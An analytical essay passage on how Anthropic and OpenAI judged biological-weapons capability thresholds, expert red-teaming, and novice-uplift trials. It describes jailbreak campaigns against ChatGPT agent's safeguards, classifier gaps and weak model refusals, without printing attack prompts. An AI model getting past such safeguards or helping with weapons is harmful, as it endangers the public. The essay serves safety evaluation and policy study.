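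The closest thing to a reply is in the system card that Mowshowitz was criticising. Anthropic wrote there that each test's threshold is a "reference point", and that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on the totality of the evidence. On this view, the process still works when a test is saturated, because no test was meant to be decisive. That is a fair answer to anyone who expected a formula, but it does not show what the experts would have had to report for the two officers to decide the other way.

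Anthropic responded to its doubts about the AI research threshold by deciding to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and it compared this caution to the ASL-3 decision for Opus 4. It took no equivalent step for CBRN-4. The evidence on CBRN-4 may have been clearer, but adding another tier of safeguards would also have taken much more work than publishing a report.

In its next major system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic came close to conceding Mowshowitz's point. It acknowledged that its judgments of what models can do "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". It also said it had found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model.

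### A new policy and a different question

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, and the card for Mythos Preview was the first it published under the new rules, which no longer required it to assign each model an AI Safety Level. Anthropic still had to say whether a model had crossed a threshold, but it put more weight on regular Risk Reports, which estimate the overall danger from all its models with their safeguards in place. If the safeguards are good enough, Anthropic may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model affects the latest Risk Report.

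The new policy also replaced CBRN-4 with CB-2. Both the wording and Anthropic's interpretation of it then changed over the following months.

| Version | Who receives the help | What counts as enough help |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4, 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Novel design, substantial acceleration or a dramatic drop in technical barriers |
| CB-2 as written in early 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | "Significantly help" with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
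| CB-2 as applied to Mythos Preview | The same | A major step-change, like continuous access to a world-leading expert |
| CB-2 by August 2026 | Well-resourced teams | Substituting for scarce human expertise |

The early 2026 threshold differed from CBRN-4 mainly in what counted as help. It was also easier to reach in one way, because its example was a team with some money and expertise rather than a state programme, but harder in another, because the weapon had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19.

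A competent team might need four years to develop a weapon without a model and two years with one. The model would speed up the work but would not replace anyone, because the team already had all the skills it needed. Halving the time could have been enough to meet the 2025 definition, but it would not meet the August 2026 definition unless the model also supplied an ability the team lacked.

The same expert assessment could therefore have different implications under different versions of the threshold. If a panel called a model a force multiplier but found little original insight, that would be worrying under the 2025 version and reassuring under the August 2026 version.

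#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic asked the experts who red-teamed Mythos Preview to compare its relevant scientific abilities with sources and human experts of differing quality. This question was more specific than the open one it had asked the only expert on Opus 4. To check the experts' findings, Anthropic had biology PhD graduates construct the same scenarios in an uplift trial and assessed how feasible their work was. It also compared the model with top performers in the US labour market at modelling how biological sequences determine function and at designing new sequences.

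This time the red-teamers gave ratings, and their median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an outside summary of the system card. A median in the middle of a short scale gives only modest support for ruling a capability out, and it hides the highest ratings, which matter most. The median would still be 2 if just over half the experts had answered 2 and the rest 4.

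The sequence test could still tell strong models apart, but Mythos Preview's result on it was not reassuring. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a companion page of the same summary, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading human experts on the test. The conclusion that Mythos Preview was below CB-2 therefore had to depend on other evidence. Anthropic cited weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and deciding which hypotheses deserve attention. Experts notice such weaknesses in conversation, but none of the listed automated tests measures them well.

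Anthropic acknowledged that, on "a very literal reading" of the CB-2 threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to the relevant actors by making those actors more productive in general. On that reading, it would have had to find that Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold. Anthropic argued that this was not the danger the threshold was meant to capture, and said it would probably revise the policy to match its intentions.

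There is a good case for Anthropic's reading. Search engines and ordinary laboratory software also make weapons scientists more productive, and a threshold that any useful tool crosses would be pointless. Anthropic also noted that its chosen standard resembled an older version of its policy, which referred to helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class state programme. But the company settled on this interpretation while assessing a model that would have crossed the threshold as literally worded, and the interpretation kept the model below it. This does not show that the reading is wrong, but it does mean that the experts' comparison with a world-leading specialist mattered only because Anthropic had first decided this was the right comparison.

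### Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the same sentence, it wrote that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Earlier that year, Anthropic had defined the threshold as the ability to "significantly help threat actors", with moderately resourced, expert-backed teams as the example.

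Anthropic's reasoning makes it unlikely that the help concerned known weapons, which belong under CB-1. If it did, the two statements might be consistent. According to Mowshowitz's account of the next Risk Report (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company presumes that well-resourced groups can already make known weapons, so AI would not greatly change what they can do. It expects AI to help such groups mainly with novel weapons.

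The word "unsafeguarded" does not resolve the conflict either, because CB-2 describes what a model can do. Good safeguards can lower the risk from a model over the threshold, but they cannot bring the model below it.

The best explanation comes from the card for Mythos Preview, where Anthropic divided possible attackers by what they could already do. It thought the model gave limited uplift to actors who could not develop such weapons themselves, but it was uncertain how much the model might speed up work by actors who already had the expertise. The statement about Mythos 5 can be read as an answer to that uncertainty. Capable groups would get a great deal of help, but the model would still not supply the judgment and ideas that turn an ordinary team into an exceptional one. On this reading, "significantly" in the Mythos 5 statement covers acceleration, while the threshold as Anthropic applied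 it required a step-change.

This is an inference from the earlier card and later accounts, but Mowshowitz's description of the Mythos 5 evidence supports it. He wrote that the results looked like considerable uplift, and that Anthropic then "moved some goalposts while mumbling about ideation and strategic judgment". Though rude, he identified the same two qualities that Anthropic had relied on for Mythos Preview. His charge about goalposts is partly fair, because Anthropic cleared the model under an interpretation that had not yet replaced the written rule. But Anthropic had announced the coming revision before it released Mythos 5, so it did not invent the distinction to clear that model.

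A model's weak strategic judgment is also an odd thing to rely on when the attacker is a team with expert backing, which may have plenty of judgment and lack only one piece of technical knowledge. Mowshowitz made a version of this objection, arguing that a group might face a single bottleneck that one exchange with a model could remove. Anthropic's position is stronger if judgment is what weapons programmes lack, because a model without it cannot replace the people who have it. But talking to the models could not show the experts which kind of expertise actually holds those programmes back.

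gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* reports that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both CB-1 and CB-2, although it had found only CB-1 crossed. gentic.news argues that findings are biased towards "not crossed" because novel-weapons capability is hard to measure, and proposes intermediate warning levels that would make uncertainty a reason for caution. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that users of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5, were sent to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when they asked a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions.

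The experts' doubts about the model's judgment therefore supported ruling out the threshold for Mythos 5, as such doubts had for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. For those earlier models, that finding meant Anthropic did not have to add protections, but with Mythos 5 it added protection anyway. This was close to the precautionary activation of 2025, but without the rule that had required it.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

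Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, covering events up to July 15. By then the novel-weapons threshold had been narrowed. Mowshowitz considered a model substituting for scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario, but worried about looking only at that path. He also objected to how such changes happen. These policies were originally meant to settle in advance what a company would do if a model reached a certain point, and he thought companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing "should not count". He now expects them to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it harmlessly, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the model seems dangerous but technically has not. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 fit those two descriptions fairly well.

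Anthropic did not claim that its models could replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons, according to a report carried by Webull. It rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. To assess capability, it considered uplift trials, comparisons with expert performance, experts' subjective impressions and how much models help with typical biological work.

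The estimate for novel weapons shows how much of the final rating is judgment. Mowshowitz reports three figures:

- a 1% to 10% chance that a given actor makes a well-resourced attempt;
- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19;
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used, deliberately or by accident.

Multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500 for each actor, and multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's overall range as about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. This range matches the result for ten such actors.

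The experts' findings about a model bear mostly on the second figure, the chance of success. That figure would rise if a model could supply missing expertise, and Mowshowitz complained that a fixed range doesn't account for this enough. He thought the other figures were low too, especially for large states that believed they could succeed, but he found an overall rating of "low, but not negligible" reasonable for now. Anthropic cannot learn from testing a model how often governments will try to build such a weapon, so even a perfect judgment on CB-2 would leave most of this uncertainty.

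The report also disclosed a gap in the safeguards that Anthropic relies on when it calls the risk low. The Next Web reported that the classifiers for biological weapons did not run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. The conversations carried a label for internal use, and Mowshowitz writes that they involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse and fixed the problem, but acknowledged that there might be similar gaps elsewhere. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. When the classifiers are off, the only protection left is that a model's capability is below the threshold, so these failures make it more important that the experts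 are right about the models.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic again concluded that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was below CB-2. The question was now whether the model would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment on LessWrong, found that the determination depended mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to provide strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and technical guidance with the right degree of confidence.

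As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its latest automated test for CB-2 on May 28, 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The test involves designing RNA sequences, and a model's score on it does not show how good its strategic advice is. Anthropic still had no automated score against which to check the experts' judgment of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

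## When outside testing changed the safeguards and not the designation

Anthropic relied increasingly on experts to show that its models were below the next threshold, while OpenAI made that argument mostly with scored tests. When OpenAI treats a model as High capability, it must also decide whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release, and outside specialists had their clearest influence on that decision. They can test whether the protections hold, and if they break one, the company has a specific flaw to fix.

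Outside testing shifted gradually from what models could do to how well their safeguards worked. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, before the company had treated any model as High. In July, outside experts examined both what ChatGPT agent could do and how well its protections worked. The High designation soon became routine, and after that a report of dangerous capability could change little unless it pointed to the Critical level.

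### Attacks on ChatGPT agent's safeguards

OpenAI reported that the 16 specialists who looked for jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent made 179 submissions. They considered 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had refused a harmless request. With guidance from a subject matter expert, OpenAI scored the conversations against rubrics based on its threat model, and 16 submissions exceeded its internal limits. For each, it either patched the weakness or decided that its policy allowed the content. It did not say how many led to a patch.

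OpenAI also used the red-teamers' hardest prompts to test the model's own training. Without classifiers, ChatGPT agent answered 87.9% of them safely, leaving about 12% for the classifiers to catch. The figure for o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI did not treat as High, was 77.9%.

FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of defence but not all. In describing this work, OpenAI acknowledged that the system depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. FAR.AI still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

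The UK institute's testing appears to have changed the safeguards most. The institute found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing, which began with o3 and an early version of the protections. All seven later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two teams met about once a week until GPT-5's release in August. The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would attack again. Unlike a criminal, the testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, study OpenAI's internal policies, and switch off individual protections. OpenAI also disabled the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

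The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. One set of weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering a check.

By the end, OpenAI wrote, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. OpenAI tried out its bans by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process, and its staff banned every tester who had been active. (A real attacker would have had more reason to hide.)

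### High as the usual result

In July 2026 OpenAI treated all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as High in biology and chemistry. The family consisted of the flagship, Sol, and two smaller, faster models released alongside it, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had never before given a family's smaller, faster models a High designation in any category. OpenAI treated updated versions of Sol and Luna the same way in August, and GPT-6 Astra in September. It was firmer about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 for life sciences research, writing that the results "met our threshold for High capability".

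OpenAI's reasoning had also changed. In 2025 it had cited an accumulation of small gains and then the need to be ready for later models. In 2026 it relied on a count of tests, treating the models as High as a precaution because three of four exceeded their indicative thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same count for Astra.

| Test | OpenAI's line | Best GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
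|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, all correct options required | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Protocol errors | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1%, refusals counted as correct | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Astra exceeds three of the lines only if OpenAI adjusts for refusals. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound on what the model could do. The model's two scores on tacit knowledge differ by about 16 of the 60 questions. Leaving refusals out instead would give a score of about 86%, which is still above the line.

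With this adjustment, a model's refusals should have little effect on its designation. Refusals lower the raw score, and OpenAI adds the points back. So outside testers who find that a model refuses too little have found a problem with its safeguards, but no new reason to move it across a capability threshold.

The count may change because OpenAI suspects that the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are saturated and is considering retiring them. That would leave one test above its threshold and one below, and OpenAI has not explained how it would treat a split. For now, the scores are enough for a High designation under OpenAI's precautionary reasoning, and agreement from outside experts serves as corroboration.

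### The case against Critical

A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 was below this level because it did not score above the threshold on any of three biological design tests.

Experts helped set those lines. For a test of predicting how well modified viral shells work, OpenAI set a line of 0.600, which it called preliminary and based on advice from inside and outside the company. Sol scored 0.529, and GPT-5.5 had scored 0.528. OpenAI set the lines for the other two tests using a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgment of its own specialists.

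One of those lines was 30%, for predicting which engineered proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI reasoned that errors compound over the many steps of a project, so a model would need a fairly high success rate at each step to change what people can do. At 30% a step, a model would complete three steps in a row less than 3% of the time. On that reasoning, the line looks cautious. But OpenAI did not publish how much the 20 experts disagreed or how it combined their answers with its own staff's.

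In September OpenAI retired the two tests whose thresholds had come from the survey and added three based on unpublished experiments, leaving four in total. GPT-6 Astra did not exceed the threshold on any of the four, and OpenAI expected to change both the methods and the thresholds again. The new tests may well be better. But replacing the old ones so soon makes it harder to see whether successive models are getting closer to Critical, though OpenAI did report results from the retired tests one last time.

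OpenAI also thinks that the need for creative ideas is a barrier to new threats, and all four of its September tests measure design. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, it asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a helpful-only version would offer dangerous ideas in response to open-ended prompts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Sequitur Research, an outside group, tested how much of a long simulated laboratory project involving harmless organisms the model could carry out alone. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result on that test.

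Outside experts therefore still had a question about capability to answer, but it was now about the Critical level. The panel had only two people, but their opinion covered something the September tests did not measure.

Experts have also helped OpenAI prepare safeguards for models that do reach Critical. OpenAI wrote four scenarios involving novel threats, with advice from independent specialists, and shared them with selected outsiders, whose work informed six new practice tasks. OpenAI reported that, in early tests, its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used to attempt the tasks.

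### GPT-5.6 Sol and the BioTIER test

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* described Sol as more capable than the GPT-5 model SecureBio had tested in 2025. On three of SecureBio's four sets of expert questions, Sol beat every model previously tested. SecureBio's specialists thought it gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", although a person still had to supply judgment and perspective.

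A report like that might have helped to settle a designation in July 2025. A year later, High was the usual designation, and a model's ability to help experts was relevant mainly to whether it should be designated Critical. OpenAI summarised SecureBio's findings in its system card and mentioned external testing in its argument against a Critical designation, but did not explain how much weight it gave them.

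OpenAI had switched off its biological classifiers for these capability tests. After it released Sol to a limited group of organisations on June 26, SecureBio tested the safeguards with BioTIER, which measures whether a model refuses dangerous questions about biology and answers harmless ones. As SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains, specialists with doctorate-level expertise wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers:

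- the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict;
- risky topics that should be open to verified researchers;
- harmless or borderline biology that should be open to everyone.

For ordinary users, a model should refuse the first two tiers and answer the third.

SecureBio found that Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with more than 90% for the best models. OpenAI's own tests of Sol without its classifiers had shown a similar pattern. Sol responded safely to severe prompts slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (94.3% versus 95.8%) and answered harmless ones much more often (98.9% versus 91.7%).

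It is hard to tell how much risk the 66% represents. SecureBio's summary has no separate figure for the most dangerous topics, and a developer may disagree with SecureBio about which biology requests are acceptable. OpenAI also argues that a single answer matters less than repeated help, because frequent refusals and bans would slow an attacker down.

If the model refused two thirds of requests at random, an attacker who needed ten answers would have to make about 30 requests, and the 20 refusals would give OpenAI a good chance of noticing. But refusals are unlikely to be random. If the model always answers questions on certain topics, someone who needs only those answers will get them without any refusals for OpenAI to notice.

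Nothing published shows that the BioTIER result changed Sol's safeguards. OpenAI said the August versions of Sol and Luna had the same safeguards as the July models.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before its release, when OpenAI could still change the model.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio received access |
| October 30 | SecureBio delivered preliminary findings |
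| November 6 | OpenAI supplied updated configurations |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivered its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI released the model |
| December 2 | SecureBio published a summary |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the same model. One had its trained refusals but no biological classifiers, one had neither, and others had all the protections planned for release. SecureBio found no distinct jump in capability. The model scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and lower on two other question sets.

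The most important finding was that the version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of one class of dangerous request. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every such request when SecureBio tested them in the same way. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all, again without the classifiers. In versions with full protection, the classifiers had blocked every such request throughout, so the weakness would probably not have reached ordinary users.

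SecureBio argued that the model's own refusals still mattered because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted users. If the classifiers miss one dangerous request in 20 and the model refuses 95% of those, one in 400 gets through, compared with nearly one in 20 if the model refuses only 2.1%. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, which OpenAI tries to make more likely by training them separately.

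SecureBio's report probably led to this change. Within a week, OpenAI corrected the behaviour SecureBio had described while keeping the same underlying model. The timing does not prove the cause, because OpenAI might have noticed the problem itself or already planned to replace that version. The retest used the same benchmark, so it shows that OpenAI fixed this weakness but is weaker evidence about similar requests outside the test.

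### Why this influence can be traced

SecureBio's finding concerned one behaviour in one version of a model, so OpenAI could check it by running the same requests on that version. The dates show that SecureBio reported the finding before the change, and the retest showed what the change had achieved.

The influence of outside testing on a designation is much harder to trace. Outsiders cannot tell whether the seven specialists who rated ChatGPT agent reported before the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and retesting could not show whether the specialists were right about novices.

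Expert judgment can leave a clear record too. The UK institute relied on its specialists' skill to find attacks, but OpenAI could then rerun each attack, patch the weakness and check whether the attack still worked. Experts may also have influenced designations more than the public record shows, through unpublished discussions.

OpenAI also has a stronger incentive to dispute a finding that a model has reached Critical than a finding about its safeguards. A Critical finding could stop development, whereas OpenAI could correct the refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra within a week and release the model on November 17.

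### Limits on the testers

SecureBio had four days to produce its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 days in all, with a week for the updated configurations. A week was enough to repeat a benchmark, but an attacker could spend months looking for weaknesses.

OpenAI also decides which versions of its models outside testers see. SecureBio controlled its own methods and checked its work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the models. But if OpenAI had supplied only fully protected versions, SecureBio would have seen every request refused and missed the underlying problem. OpenAI reported that in 2025 it also provided the biological queries that the UK and US government institutes used to test its safeguards.

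The public learned of the refusal problem 15 days after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, so other specialists had no chance to question the fix before launch.

Pre-launch results can also go out of date, because developers keep adjusting their safeguards. When SecureBio repeated BioTIER on models already in use, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 74% of the high-risk prompts, up from 46%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign and borderline prompts on October 29, 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing almost every high-risk one. xAI's Grok 4.7 became less strict, refusing 88.5% of the high-risk prompts in early October and about 80% a month later.

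## Whether controlled trials bore out the experts

Experts' opinions about how much a model would help a beginner are much harder to check than a reported jailbreak, because checking them requires observing beginners in a laboratory over time. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025. It published the results in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, so the results did not inform the 2025 decisions.

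### Four people against five

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 novices. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3 from the start and GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions. The models ran without safety classifiers.

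Each participant had up to 156 hours in a working laboratory over eight weeks. The tasks resembled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals without instructions, chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI helped design it, but the team registered its main measure in advance.

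Four people with models completed the core tasks, and five people without them did. The table compares the results with the rates the team had assumed when choosing the size of the trial. (The counts for single tasks follow from the published ratios and differences.)

| Task | Assumed, internet | Assumed, with models | Actual, internet | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% (42 people) | 68.8% (53 people) |
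| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% (14) | 15.6% (12) |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% (9) | 18.2% (14) |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% (5) | 5.2% (4) |

One more success in the group with models would have tied the two groups at five successes each. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* puts it, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 in favour of the group with models. For the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

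The trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, was low because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues put it at 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, and at 73% for an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to about 17%. With five completions in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 for a significant result under the trial's own test.

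The result is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. The team designed the trial to detect a gain of 21.6 percentage points, about three times the largest gain in the interval.

Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues also pooled results across the tasks, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For the three core tasks together, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The two differ because the method uses performance on the other tasks to estimate an outcome that hardly anyone achieved. This is reasonable, but the estimate then depends on how similar the tasks are.

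People with models also got further before they failed. They had a higher completion rate than people without models on 21 of the 22 monitored steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. That group also had a higher success rate in cell culture, a difference that was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session.

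### A large effect on computer tasks

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported a much larger effect in the same month. The trial compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems solvable at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest sets. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

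The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7% and those without scored 5.1%. Specialists average 22.1% on that test, so models took novices from far below specialists to slightly above them. Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, says the same happened on several benchmarks.

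The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Some participants must have asked the wrong questions, rejected good answers or failed to recognise which answer was good. Most participants (89.6%) said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, so refusals were probably not the main obstacle.

Zhang's interval begins almost exactly where that of Hong and colleagues ends, but Zhang's ratio concerns the odds of answering a problem correctly, while Hong's concerns the share of people who finished several weeks of laboratory work. In a test, novices are also given the problem, usually in an expert's vocabulary. In a laboratory, they have to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand. Someone might therefore copy a correct answer into a test but be unable to obtain or use the same answer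 in a laboratory.

Anthropic's uplift trial had people write plans, so it is closer to Zhang's study than to the laboratory trial. The uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, but the model's effect on what people can physically do could still be much smaller.

### Tacit knowledge or bad advice

The laboratory trial gives some support to each side of the dispute over whether a lack of tacit knowledge holds beginners back.

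Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and judging the health of cells are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them increasingly thought a model would have helped. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture.

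But cell culture depends heavily on these skills, and more than half of the people who had only the internet succeeded at it. Hong and colleagues write that this was much more than anticipated, although they had assumed a rate of 53% when planning the trial. Many beginners learned this supposedly tacit skill in a few weeks without a teacher.

The largest gap between expectation and result was in DNA assembly, which depends partly on computer-based analysis. Participants had to work out which fragments and materials to use, and according to Hong and colleagues, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. The group with models submitted its first material requests sooner than the group without them, but arrived at correct requests at about the same rate.

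SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, later examined participants' conversations with the models. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, their analysis, *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), found that the models often gave incorrect advice. This suggested that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

The models' bad advice explains their limited benefit better than it explains the beginners' failures. The internet group got no advice from the models and did about as badly at DNA assembly, so the task was hard with or without a model. The analysis also does not show how many people would have succeeded with correct advice, since they would still have had to carry it out.

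How long the 2025 result will hold depends on why beginners fail. If they fail because they cannot learn manual skills from text, a better chatbot may change little. If they fail because the model chooses the wrong materials, a more accurate model could remove the obstacle even if beginners gained no physical skill. The evidence on DNA assembly supports the second explanation for that task, which is a reason not to apply the result to the models of late 2026.

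### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's result before anyone knew it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the predictions of virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Median forecast, internet | Median forecast, with models |
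|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists made the least accurate predictions despite knowing the most about the work, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

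The virologists' main mistake was overestimating beginners. They expected 30% to complete the core tasks without any model, more than four times the actual share. Their median forecasts with and without a model imply an improvement of about 1.3 times, which is close to the later pooled estimate of 1.32 and smaller than the doubling the superforecasters expected. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what any one person believed. People who do these procedures routinely seem to have forgotten how hard they are to learn, and the seven specialists who assessed ChatGPT agent for OpenAI may have made the same error.

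Experts made the opposite mistake about tests. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), an earlier study by the same institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

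Parry and colleagues report that models improved on such tests faster than most forecasters had expected in the near term. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Beating individuals is an easier standard than matching a top team. An earlier AI Frontiers article, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, used the same test to argue that public models risked "turning amateurs into capable threat actors".

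Experts underestimated how quickly test scores would rise and overestimated how much a high-scoring model would help a beginner. The first mistake would make a developer prepare too late and the second would make it see danger too soon, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out in a particular decision.

The epidemic forecasts are for 2028, so nobody can check them yet. When 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak that year, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if 25% of participants in a later trial succeeded with models and 5% without. They thought such a result was unlikely soon, predicting that 7% would succeed with models in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

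### How the testers' reports compare

The qualitative predictions of the people who tested the models in 2025 were more accurate than the forecasters' numerical ones. OpenAI's seven specialists and Deloitte's red-teamers had described models that helped with parts of the work but made serious errors. Similarly, the models in the laboratory trial helped people with single steps but often gave bad advice, and they did not increase the number who finished.

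These reports fit the laboratory result better than test scores above an expert baseline do. Anyone who took the virology scores as a measure of what a beginner could do would have expected many more completions. But the testers' caveats were vague enough to fit many outcomes. "Still needs laboratory skill" would have been just as true if the models had doubled the number of successes, and no tester gave a number that could be checked against the trial.

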